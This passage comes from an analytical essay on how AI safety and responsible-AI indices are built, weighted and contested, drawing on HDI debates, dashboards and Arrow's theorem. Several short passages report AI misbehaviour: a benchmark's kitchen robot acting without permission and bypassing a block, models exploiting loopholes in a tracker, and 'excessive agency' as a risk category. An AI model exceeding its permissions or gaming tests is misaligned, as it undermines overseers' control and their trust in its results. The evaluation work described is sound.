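The two indices also measure policy differently. In the policy and governance section of the Vibrancy Tool, where the United Kingdom does particularly well, Fattorini and colleagues count things such as AI laws, national strategies and mentions of AI in legislation. Adeleke and colleagues instead ask what each policy covers, whether the government consulted anyone and whether an agency is responsible for carrying it out. A country with many short, vague laws would do better under the first method than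 the second. The indices also cover different periods, with the evidence for the responsible AI index running from November 2023 to September 2025.

China's rank is much more sensitive to the method than the other two. In some tests, civil society counts for a third of each dimension instead of a tenth, which probably hurts China because independent groups have little freedom to campaign there. Adeleke and colleagues left tests that used a geometric mean out of the published ranges because so many countries have zeros, although those tests moved countries' ranks the most. The zeros are a reasonable argument for keeping the arithmetic mean, but leaving those tests out makes the ranking look more stable.

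Singapore, like the United States, ranks higher in Tortoise's index than in the responsible AI index, where it comes 40th rather than third. This may be partly because Singapore often prefers guidance to legislation, as with its 2024 framework for generative AI, and the responsible AI index gives guidelines fewer points than laws.

All of the top ten countries in Tortoise's 2023 ranking except Finland also appear in the responsible AI index. Among these nine, the rank correlation between the two indices is −0.43, so the countries with more AI capacity tend to rank lower for responsible AI. This doesn't mean that AI capacity makes governments careless, because all nine are near the top for capacity, where small differences decide the order, and the correlation across all countries could well be positive. But it does show that a capacity ranking would be a misleading guide to safety.

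### A readiness assessment that doesn't rank

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers a much narrower subject: how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of the most capable AI systems. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November 2026. The report uses 22 indicators in six dimensions, including whether a country can test models for dangerous behaviour, control what AI agents are allowed to do and respond to an emergency. It does not cover the price of smartphones or the gender gap in mobile internet use, which are both indicators in the responsible AI index.

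A country could do well in one of these assessments and badly in the other. It might have strong labour protections, good schools and a transparent government but nobody who can test a frontier model, or it might have an excellent testing institute but no way for people to challenge an AI system's decisions about them.

The World Internet Conference sorts each country's arrangements into tiers and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Its main findings are about groups of countries. In the laws and institutions dimension, 51% of assessments fall into the top two tiers, compared with 27% for accountability, which includes responsibility for AI agents and supply chains. Only 6 of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

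Adams and colleagues, using a different method and far more countries, also conclude that governments have been better at writing rules than at applying them. They found evidence that governments were putting their policies into practice in just 55% of the cases where a policy was active. This shared conclusion seems safer than any single country's rank, though both projects rely on public information and would miss work that governments keep secret.

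### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between indices is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Averaging the scores of two equally accurate indices halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of r, the average has (1 + r)/2 of the error variance of a single index. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 90%, so the second index adds very little.

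Dimensions within a single index can also overlap. Campello and colleagues found that Tortoise's scores for research correlate at 0.86 with those for commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent. These four dimensions account for 79% of the weight, so any overlap between them can substantially affect the ranking.

To reduce this effect, the researchers recalculated the ranking with a Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that can treat two correlated dimensions as partly redundant. If two dimensions have a weight of 0.5 each and an overlap of 0.2, each keeps a weight of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the higher score. A country with scores of 80 and 40 then gets 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 64, instead of 60 under a simple mean. Raising the 40 to 80 adds 16 points instead of 20, because the second high score partly repeats the first.

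The researchers kept Tortoise's weights and tried two ways of calculating the overlaps from the correlations. With the first, the top four stayed the same, but South Korea overtook Canada and Germany overtook Israel. With the second, South Korea also overtook the United Kingdom, and India replaced Finland in tenth place. Across all 62 countries, the first method reversed Tortoise's order for about 21% of country pairs and the second for about 29%. The United States and China stayed first and second in both.

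The OECD warns, though, that correlated measures aren't always redundant. Strong research and a strong AI industry may help each other, and an index of capacity might reasonably count both in full. It therefore helps to look at where the data come from.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) study places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer. To check that their sample was varied, they gave each country a composite score from six equally weighted groups of measures. The nineteen scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The European Union, the twentieth jurisdiction, has no score.

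Many of the ingredients are themselves indices or come from the same organisation:

- Stanford's AI Index project supplies two of the five economic measures, on investment and on how widely people use AI. Its Vibrancy Tool is also one of six measures of resources and computing power. When no data are missing, about 9% of the composite comes from Stanford.
- The democracy and governance group includes both the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Both of those cover infrastructure and human capital, so a well-educated country with good networks gets credit for them twice.
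- The same group scores a country's AI legislation directly and then counts regulation again through the Preparedness Index.
- The defence group averages a country's rank for military spending with its rank for military power, which presumably depends on spending too.

Schwab and colleagues avoid one obvious case of double counting by giving an EU member the higher of its national and EU scores for AI legislation instead of both. The remaining overlaps matter little here because the researchers use the composite only to show that their sample covers a wide range of countries. The overlaps would matter more if an investor or a ministry used the composite to judge France (8.15) and Kenya (3.42).

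The Global Index on Responsible AI also takes all 15 of its enabling conditions from outside sources. Its figures on labour rights and access to public information come from the World Justice Project, which surveys people and experts about the law. Its rule-of-law figure comes from a World Bank measure that is partly based on the same project's data. Adeleke and colleagues checked for correlations above 0.92 between indicators and found none, but that test would miss two indicators that share some evidence and are only moderately correlated.

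An index can also count a single law many times. The responsible AI index accepts the EU's AI Act as equivalent to a national framework, and 15 of its top 20 countries are EU members. According to the foundation president Vilas Dhar, who wrote a foreword for Adams and colleagues, the Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition. Counting the Act for each member state is fair in that it applies in all of them, but the high ranks of Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia do not show that three governments separately developed strong AI rules.

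Some people also work on more than one assessment. Yi Zeng, who is on the AI Safety Index panel, co-leads the World Internet Conference programme that produced the readiness report, and two SaferAI researchers are among its contributors. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and experts can apply different standards to companies and countries. Still, anyone counting the indices that support a conclusion should first check how many separate groups of people and data sources are behind them.

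## Do dashboards and wellbeing measures avoid the problems of a single score?

A publisher that can't defend its weights can leave out the total score and publish the separate measurements as a dashboard. Economists have argued over that choice for as long as the Human Development Index (HDI) has existed. Their dispute produced a technique that works on AI indices, which is to calculate how much of one good thing offsets a given loss of another in the total score.

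### Haq's case for one number

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist, started the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) annual Human Development Report. He wanted to end the dominance of gross national product, a measure of a country's total income that leaves out how long people live and whether they can read. The economist Amartya Sen, who helped him devise the report's Human Development Index, was sceptical at first. In a 1999 essay for UNDP's *Ten Years of Human Development*, Sen recalls asking why a report full of detailed tables should prominently feature a crude summary of them.

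Haq agreed that the number would be crude, but he thought people would look at the tables respectfully and then go back to GNP whenever they needed a summary. He wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP—just one number" that took more account of how people live.

Sen came to believe that Haq was right, because the index drew readers into the tables. This is an insider's impression, and there was no edition without the index for comparison. A year later, in *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000), perhaps the HDI's principal author, warned that it would be "a great mistake" to concentrate too much on it. The two positions are compatible if the index is meant to attract attention to the tables.

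Sen also thought that no technical procedure could settle the weights, and that people should argue about them in public. UNDP wrote in its 1991 report that there was "some way to go" before anyone could confidently base key policy decisions on the HDI (quoted in Sagar and Najam, 1998).

### What is a year of life worth?

People can't argue about weights in public if they don't know what the weights imply. Health, education and income count equally in the HDI, but that doesn't reveal how many dollars make up for a year of life. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) contain what a reader needs to work it out:

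1. The health index is (life expectancy − 20) / 65, so 20 years scores 0 and 85 years scores 1.
2. The income index is ln(income / 100) / ln(750), where ln is the natural logarithm. It runs from 0 at $100 per person to 1 at $75,000, in dollars that allow for differences in local prices. The logarithm makes an extra dollar count for less in a richer country.
3. The education index is the average of two indices of years of schooling.
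4. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices.

In Benin, where life expectancy is 60.8 years and income per person is $3,806, income has to rise by about 8.9%, or $339, to keep the HDI the same when life expectancy falls by one year. The health index is proportional to life expectancy minus 20, which is 40.8, so losing a year cuts it by about 2.45%. The income index therefore has to rise by about 2.45%. It is proportional to the natural log of income divided by $100, which is ln(38.06), or 3.64. An increase of 2.45% in that figure is 0.089, which corresponds to a rise in income of about 8.9%.

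In general, a year of life is worth income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20). This rate applies to small changes. Making up for the loss of a whole year takes slightly more than the formula gives, about $364 in Benin.

The table adds Kuwait, with figures from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025). It also shows what a year would be worth if UNDP kept today's scales but returned to the arithmetic mean it used before 2010.

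| | Benin | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $3,806 | $56,612 |
| Life expectancy | 60.8 years | 80.4 years |
| Value of a year, geometric mean | $339 (8.9% of income) | $5,941 (10.5% of income) |
| Value of a year, arithmetic mean | $388 (10.2% of income) | $5,766 (10.2% of income) |

Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth the same share of income everywhere. The geometric mean multiplies that value by the income index divided by the health index. Benin scores lower on income (0.550) than on health (0.628), so a year of life there is worth less than under the arithmetic mean.

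The effect becomes extreme near the bottom of the income scale, where a few cents can raise the income index by a large percentage. In an imaginary country with an income of $110 per person and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth about $11 under the arithmetic mean and 35 cents under the geometric mean.

When UNDP switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean, it lowered the value of a year of life, meaning the extra income that would raise the score as much, in all but eight of 169 countries. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) put that value at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that raised Zimbabweans' average income by 52 cents a year and shortened their lives by a year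 would have raised the country's score.

### Is that a fair reading of the index?

Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the report, argued in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead a life they value, and doesn't put a price on life. Income contributes a great deal to those opportunities when people lack food and shelter, and very little once they are rich. The large ratio between rich and poor countries therefore reflects how little an extra dollar does for people in a rich country.

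He also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country that has just suffered an epidemic. The country should now care more about health, but the arithmetic mean would give its health gains no more weight than before.

The formula does favour whichever of health and income a country is further behind on. If Benin's life expectancy fell by ten years, the value of a further year would rise from $339 to about $450, while under the arithmetic mean it would stay at $388. Many poor countries get low values for a further year of life because they are even further behind on income than on health.

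In his reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) agreed that the old formula had been wrong to let one dimension offset another at a constant rate. But he found the defence inconsistent. The only purpose of changing the formula was to alter the exchange rates between dimensions, so if those rates don't matter, UNDP had no reason to change it.

Ravallion's argument is stronger, because a government that adopts an HDI target also adopts the formula's trade-offs between income, health and education, whatever its designers intended. Brunei, for example, aims to be in the world's top ten by 2035, according to Zoundi, who works at UNDP's Human Development Report Office. It ranked 60th in the 2025 report, and its income of $75,827 per person was already above the $75,000 cap, so more growth can't raise its HDI or make up for a fall in life expectancy. Putting health and education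 ahead of income may be sensible for a rich country, but here the priority results from a cap that few Bruneians will have heard of.

Choosing a different formula doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) also found that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible tradeoffs between components, while the HDI has more sensible rankings. Choosing a formula by only one of these criteria could easily make the other worse.

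### The argument for a dashboard

Sen returned to the question in 2008, when French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked him, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring social progress. Its 2009 report recommended tracking several dimensions of people's lives, including health, education, political voice and security, and using a separate dashboard to show whether current living standards could last. The commission compared a single total to a car instrument that merges speed and remaining fuel into one number. A driver needs the two figures separately to know when to slow down and when to refuel.

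The commission didn't reject totals altogether. It wanted statistical offices to publish the data that others would need to build their own indices.

The car is a good analogy for someone who has to act on each reading, such as a minister or a company's head of safety, but it works less well for someone choosing between two cars. A buyer comparing Aster and Birch, the fictional AI companies, has to weigh the separate results if the newspaper doesn't.

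The quickest way to compare Aster and Birch is to count wins. Aster does better on outside testing and whistleblowing, and Birch on reporting incidents, so Aster wins two to one. Counting wins is also an aggregation rule, which weights every row equally and ignores the size of each lead. If the newspaper split whistleblowing into two rows, one for the policy and one for protection against retaliation, and Aster did better on both, Aster would win three to one. The newspaper would have given whistleblowing more influence without publishing a weight. The order of the rows probably matters too, since a reader in a hurry may stop after the first few.

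A dashboard can also leave out the same things as a single score. The three parts of the HDI are national averages, so printing them side by side wouldn't show how unequally health, schooling and income are distributed. UNDP publishes a version of the index that marks countries down for inequality in all three. Nepal's score falls from 0.622 to 0.437 in that version, which would move it from UNDP's medium category to its low one if the same cut-offs applied.

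### Can readers set the weights themselves?

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, is a compromise between a dashboard and a single score. It covers eleven topics, such as housing, jobs, health and life satisfaction, and lets visitors to its website rate the importance of each from 0 to 5. The site then ranks countries by their weighted average. If someone gives health a 5 and everything else a 1, health gets a third of the weight (5/15). Only the ratios between ratings matter, so rating every topic 5 produces the same ranking as rating every topic 1.

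This follows Sen's advice, since users have to decide what they care about before they see the ranking. But the OECD still chooses the topics, the indicators within each topic and the scale for each indicator. Users can't add a topic, and because the site takes an arithmetic mean, they can't stop good scores on other topics from making up for bad health. A personal ranking is also less useful to a public body, which has to give reasons that apply to everyone.

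Adjustable weights would make little difference to the AI Safety Index, because the July 2026 letter grades put most pairs of companies in the same order whatever the weights. A website with sliders for the weights would mainly show visitors that the top four companies stay in the same order. This would usefully answer the suspicion that the institute picked its weights to favour someone, but it couldn't correct an incorrect benchmark result on the grading sheet.

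### Dashboards for AI models

Some goals for AI models conflict, which is a good reason to report their results separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and says there is no framework for navigating such trade-offs. A hospital and a games company could reasonably make different choices, but an average would hide the trade-offs from both.

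The Center for AI Safety partly follows this advice. Its dashboard has separate leaderboards for text skills, visual skills and risk. The center runs the tests itself, so it can compare different companies' models on the same tasks. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both skills leaderboards but came ninth on risk, a contrast that a single average would have hidden.

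Within the risk leaderboard, though, the center's Risk Index averages six very different tests. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model at launch, scoring 33.6 out of 100, where lower is safer. A model could get the same score by being moderately risky on all six tests or by failing two completely and doing almost perfectly on the other four, a difference most buyers would want to know about.

Other organisations can then include the average in their own scores. The Future of Life Institute lists the center's benchmarks among its indicators, and readers cannot tell from a company's final grade how its model did on the virology test.

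Scores for models also depend on the year in which somebody chose the weights. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to give AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. Nine months later, Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced new weights for a version planned for the third quarter of 2026:

| Change in weight | Categories |
|---|---|
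| Cut from 25% to 20% | Security |
| Cut from 20% to 16% | Reliability, privacy |
| Raised from 15% to 16% | Transparency, safety |
| Dropped, previously 5% | Reputation |
| Added at 16% | Excessive agency |

"Excessive agency" means that a system goes beyond its task or permissions. The alliance added it because companies increasingly use AI agents, which act with little supervision. It dropped reputation because that category mixed the vendor's record with the model's behaviour. Both are good reasons, but they don't explain why security should count for 20% rather than 25%. Catteddu's more general reason is that different kinds of AI service carry different risks, which is an argument for several sets of weights. The alliance plans to adjust the scoring by type of service.

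Suppose a model scores 60 for both transparency and safety, and 90 for each of the other four old categories. Its old total is 81. If it scores 90 for excessive agency, its new total is 80.4, almost the same. If it scores 50, its total falls to 74, although the model itself hasn't changed. A buyer who requires at least 80 would then reject a model that passed under the old weights.

Ravallion's method works here too. Under the old weights, one extra point on security made up for losing 1.67 points on transparency, and under the new ones it makes up for losing 1.25. Publishing these exchange rates would take one extra table, and buyers would probably find them easier to dispute than percentage weights.

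The new version will also have a confidence index, based on how many separate testing systems contributed to a score. Using several systems can help catch mistakes in any one of them. But if they all use similar attacks and miss the same weakness, the confidence index will rise even though they add little new evidence.

### Twenty-two parameters for a robot

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed benchmark for whether people can keep control of robots. It covers seven dimensions, including unauthorised actions, recovery from failures and how quickly a human can intervene. Eighteen measurements are combined into four group scores, which are then combined into a total. The researchers count 22 free parameters, one weight for each measurement and each group, though only 17 are free if the weights in each set must add up to 100%. They acknowledge that they haven't calibrated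 these weights against evidence, and recommend equal weights as a neutral default.

But equal weights at both levels favour some dimensions, because the groups are different sizes. Unauthorised action has a group to itself and gets 25% of the total. Portability, which is whether a robot still obeys its rules in a new setting, is one of five measurements in its group and gets 5%. The robot's behaviour when its sensors or other systems deteriorate gets 6.25%. Unauthorised action counts five times as much as portability because of how the researchers sorted the measurements, though there may be good reasons to weight it that heavily.

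In the worked example, a kitchen robot can't find a mug and opens a cabinet without the required permission. It finishes the task but scores 0.58 out of 1 on the group of measurements for unauthorised action. It loses points for the unauthorised act and for bypassing the block, but gets full marks on the third measurement because it committed no violation there. It also gets 0.6 for the completeness of its records. If it did everything else perfectly, its total would be about 0.88.

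That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own principle that a scoring system should penalise violations rather than average them away. As another safeguard, they mark a run as invalid when the robot oversteps its authority, even if it completes the task. The invalid mark is probably more useful than the 0.88 to someone deciding whether to let the robot into a kitchen. Qin and colleagues also report every dimension separately and recommend recalculating the rankings under at least three sets of weights. If the order of the robots changes, readers at least learn that it depends on the choice of weights.

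### Measuring what AI does to people's lives

A model can do well on all these tests and still leave its users lonelier or worse at their jobs. In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing AI's effects on human wellbeing. Developers work out whom their system affects, choose indicators from areas of life such as health, work and community, collect data over time and use the results to improve the system. This produces a dashboard for one product, but because developers choose indicators that suit their own product, outsiders can't easily use the results to compare two companies.

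Benchmarks make comparison easier by testing what a chatbot writes. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the American technology company Gloo and its research partners introduced in 2025, has 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, from finances to close relationships. Language models judge the open-ended answers, and a geometric mean combines the seven scores. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

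One of the seven areas is faith and spirituality, where the models did particularly badly. Because the total is a geometric mean, a low score in this area can pull it down even if the model gives excellent advice on health and money. Gloo's main customers are churches, and many of them would consider that effect correct. A secular school choosing a chatbot might not, and it would do better to read the seven scores than the total.

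HumanAgencyBench, also from 2025, tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions. Its six dimensions include asking questions when a request is unclear, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation, so a user who relied on the overall score would have chosen the developer that did worst on what may be the most worrying dimension.

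Studies of users come closer to measuring wellbeing itself. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who went without one for four weeks.

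| Method | What it observes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 assessment | Indicators that a developer chooses for its own product | How that product compares with others |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark, HumanAgencyBench | A model's answers to set prompts | Whether anyone's life improves or gets worse |
| Survey of users | What people say about their use and how they feel | Whether the chatbot caused the feelings |
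| Four-week trial with random assignment | Differences between versions of the chatbot in that period | Effects over years, or on people who don't use it |

A better trial would give some people access to a chatbot, ask others to do without, and follow both groups for a year or more. It would measure outcomes such as sleep, friendships and exam results as well as self-reports. Even this trial would miss effects on people who don't use chatbots. If a teenager in the comparison group lost friends who preferred talking to a chatbot, the chatbot would look less harmful than it was.

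## Why do the disputes over method persist?

Evidence can settle some disputes over AI safety scores, but others are about what the scores should reward. Evidence can show that a benchmark average doesn't match its parts, or that BLOOM-Z lost a point because the scorers missed a paper. But a large part of the argument between EleutherAI and the transparency index's team was over how many points a company deserves for open weights, which no document can establish.

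These disagreements continue after corrections because nobody has a record of disasters to check the scores against, and because "safe" is a term of praise as well as a description. In addition, every rule for combining rankings gives odd results in some cases, and many of the people who produce the scores are also campaigners.

### Checking scores against disasters

The disputes persist partly because an AI safety index's grades are hard to check against outcomes. Such an index covers about nine companies, and the catastrophes it focuses on most are rare or have never happened. A credit-rating agency, by contrast, grades thousands of borrowers, and some default every year, so anyone can check whether borrowers with low grades default more often.

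Suppose that the three best companies in an index each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the other six each have a 3% chance. That difference would matter a great deal, but there would still be an 81% chance (0.99³ × 0.97⁶) of no catastrophe that year. If one company did cause a catastrophe, the chance that it was one of the bottom six would be 86%, compared with 67% if all nine were equally dangerous. One catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish a good index from a useless one.

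The incidents of 2026 might seem to offer a partial test of the December 2025 scores. (The July 2026 scores can't be used because the reviewers had already read about the incidents.) In the introduction to its July report, the Future of Life Institute mentions wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's possible role in the strike on the school in Minab. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the three highest scores in December. If three of the eight companies had been linked to harm at random, the chance of it being these three would have been 1 in 56. Taken at face value, this means that a high safety score predicts harm. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) is about the contrast between a company's safety ranking and its reported link to a strike.

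There are better explanations:

- **Exposure.** These companies' products are among the most widely used, so they have more chances to go wrong. A fair comparison would need incidents per million users or per military contract.
- **Attribution.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. If he doesn't know, an index maker can't decide whether to count the strike.
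- **Timing.** The strike came less than three months after the December edition. Some of the lawsuits date from 2025, so the deaths behind them came before the scores or at about the same time.
- **Selection.** The introduction isn't a full list of incidents. It leaves out Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent, for example.

Eight companies and a handful of incidents are too few for any statistical method to correct for all of this. A proper test would set the list of outcomes in advance and run for years. By the time it ended, the companies would have replaced their models and the institute would probably have changed some of its indicators.

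Smaller failures are easier to count. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of scenarios, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These rates fit the three companies' July grades. A Google model's rate of 62.8% doesn't fit the company's third place, though another Google model did best at resisting hidden instructions. The tracker is a more useful check than the lawsuits because every model faces the same test. Someone still has to decide which failures count as evidence about safety, and whether a model that cheats on a test is also more likely to help cause a disaster.

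### A word that describes and praises

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship to explain why some arguments over words never end. The teams play a game like skittles, without points or official judges, and the champion is whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, while others rely on direction, height, swerve or spin. Every team's supporters call it the true champion and try to convert the others. They all understand bowling and can give good reasons for their view, but nothing could prove that speed matters more than spin.

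Gallie thought that "art" and "democracy" work like this. He set out conditions for such a concept, and AI safety meets most of them:

| Gallie's condition | In the championship | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The word gives credit for an achievement | "Champions" is praise | Companies want people to call them safe |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, height, swerve, spin | Testing, safeguards, governance, openness and more |
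| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Each team's supporters do | Reviewers set their own weights |
| New circumstances can change what counts | A new alley may suit a different style | Military use became an indicator in 2026 |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently | Supporters argue with each other | Mistral disputes the index's questions |

Gallie also faced the objection that the teams might be playing different games under one name. He replied that they are playing the same game if they all learned it from an example whose authority they all accept. AI safety fits this test less well. SaferAI takes its example from aviation and nuclear power, but a parent worried about chatbots and suicide may have no interest in how a nuclear plant manages risk. Some disputes about AI safety are probably about two subjects that share a name, and publishing separate scores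 for present harms and loss of control would end those. Others would remain, because even within the current harms domain reviewers still have to weigh missing watermarks against defence contracts.

Even if Gallie is right, some questions are still matters of fact, such as whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy. Bowker (2026) points out in *When I say essentially contested concept* that not every contested concept meets Gallie's conditions.

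### Can a measure with values in it be objective?

Some scientific findings also depend on concepts like these. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such findings mixed claims, meaning empirical statements about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable rests on a value judgement. One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower wellbeing. Researchers can test that with surveys and stress hormones, but first they have to decide what wellbeing is.

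Psychologists define wellbeing in three main ways: as a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel more cheerful, rate his life the same as before and lose touch with his neighbours. Three studies of people like him, each using a different definition, could each correctly find a different result: that chatbots raise wellbeing, leave it unchanged or lower it.

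Alexandrova separates this from more familiar ways in which values enter science, such as guiding which subjects scientists study, how they treat the people in their experiments and how much evidence they demand before they warn the public about a drug. A scientist could settle all of those questions and still not know what to count as wellbeing. The same goes for "safer" in a claim such as "companies with outside auditors are safer". The Paruolo paper on rankings makes a similar point about the Human Development Index, whose creators made value judgements when they chose its three dimensions and when they weighted them equally.

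Index makers could try to avoid these disputes by removing the value judgement from their claims. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features that somebody's ideal requires. An index maker who only estimated could write that Anthropic's framework meets 34% of SaferAI's criteria, and let readers decide whether those criteria amount to safety. This would be more honest than giving only a grade, but somebody would still have to defend the choice of criteria, because the estimate is only useful if the ideal behind them matters.

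Alexandrova argues that mixed claims should stay in science and can be objective if researchers uncover the value assumptions in their methods, check whether those assumptions hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties.

The AI Safety Index follows these rules unevenly. Its grading scales and equal domain weights are public, but the reviewers' weights within each domain aren't. It does rather well on the second rule at the top of the table, because no choice of domain weights changes the order of the top four on the letter grades. Someone who cares only about present harms and someone who cares only about extinction can therefore both accept that Anthropic did better than Meta, though they can't both be expected to accept that xAI came seventh. On the third rule, the institute surveys the companies and relies on experts, but the relevant parties surely include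 the people who use AI systems or would suffer if one failed.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Index makers sometimes hope that a better formula will settle the argument. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings, no perfect formula exists. Suppose that several indicators each rank at least three companies, and a rule combines these rankings into one. It would be reasonable to want all of the following:

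- The rule gives a consistent order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every indicator puts Aster above Birch, so does the final ranking.
- No single indicator always decides the result, whatever the others show.
- The order of Aster and Birch depends only on how the indicators rank those two, and not on where a third company stands.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all four conditions. The obvious rule, which is to put Aster above Birch if most indicators do, fails the first one. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a test in which three AI models answered questions on formal logic:

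| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so the ranking is circular. The researchers found circular rankings in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

Counting every win avoids the circle but breaks the last condition. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, imagine three models and nine tasks. The order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks and 3, 1, 2 on the remaining two. If a model gets a win each time it beats another model on a task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Then a fourth model joins. It loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three of them.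 Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so model 2 takes the lead, although the order of the original three hasn't changed on any task. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an index that averages comparable scores. In the AI Safety Index, adding a new company can't change the order of OpenAI and Meta, because each company's grade points depend only on its own grades. But averaging requires someone to decide that a point in one domain is worth the same as a point in another, and people were already arguing about that value judgement.

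The problem can also return through normalisation. Suppose that Aster scores 80 and 40 on two indicators, Birch 60 and 55, and a third company, Cedar, 40 and 60. If the min-max scale runs from the worst company to the best, Birch beats Aster by 0.63 to 0.50. A fourth company, Dogwood, then joins with scores of 50 and 0, worse than Aster and Birch on both indicators. Its zero stretches the second scale and shrinks Birch's advantage there, so Aster now beats Birch by 0.83 to 0.71. Fixed limits, such as the newspaper's 50 days, prevent this reversal.

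The theorem does apply to methods such as Athanassoglou's, which treat each set of weights as a voter and combine the rankings they produce, so these methods can't produce a result that is beyond reasonable objection either.

### Variety makes a benchmark less stable

Arrow proved that a problem must exist, but not how large it is. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure it in 18 real benchmarks that combine many tasks, seven based on average scores and eleven on ranks. For each benchmark, they calculated diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and sensitivity, meaning how far models could move in the final ranking after changes that should not matter.

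For the benchmarks based on ranks, the irrelevant change was to add weaker models. In one case, adding the weaker four-fifths of the models changed the order of the top fifth. For the benchmarks based on scores, the researchers mixed random answers into a task's answer key. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but brings their scores closer together, so the task counts for less in the average.

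The more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive it was. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes: a benchmark that repeats one task many times and one that ranks models at random. This is a problem for anyone who wants a broad index with a stable ranking. But the pattern comes from 18 benchmarks and may not hold for others, and the researchers measured the largest change they could produce, which may be much larger than a typical one. A defender of average scores could also argue that the second kind of change is relevant, since an average is supposed to respond to the size of the gaps between scores.

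The result helps explain why the AI Safety Index is fairly stable. On Zhang and Hardt's scale, a diversity of 0 means that every task gives the same order, and 1 means that the orders look random. The July letter grades for the six domains score between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how one treats ties. The domains mostly agree, which keeps the ranking stable but also means that they add less variety than their names suggest.

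Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic about combining rankings. Arrow's first condition requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings usually have some structure. For example, when models are ordered by size, scores on each measure may peak at one size and fall on either side of it. With an odd number of measures, majority comparisons then can't form a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

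The main test covered almost 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects. Majority comparisons gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one of accuracy and two of efficiency. Safety indices tend to resemble the mixed case, because they combine such different things as bug bounties and lobbying. Even so, comparing the nine companies domain by domain on the July letter grades produces no circles, only a tie between xAI and Alibaba Cloud.

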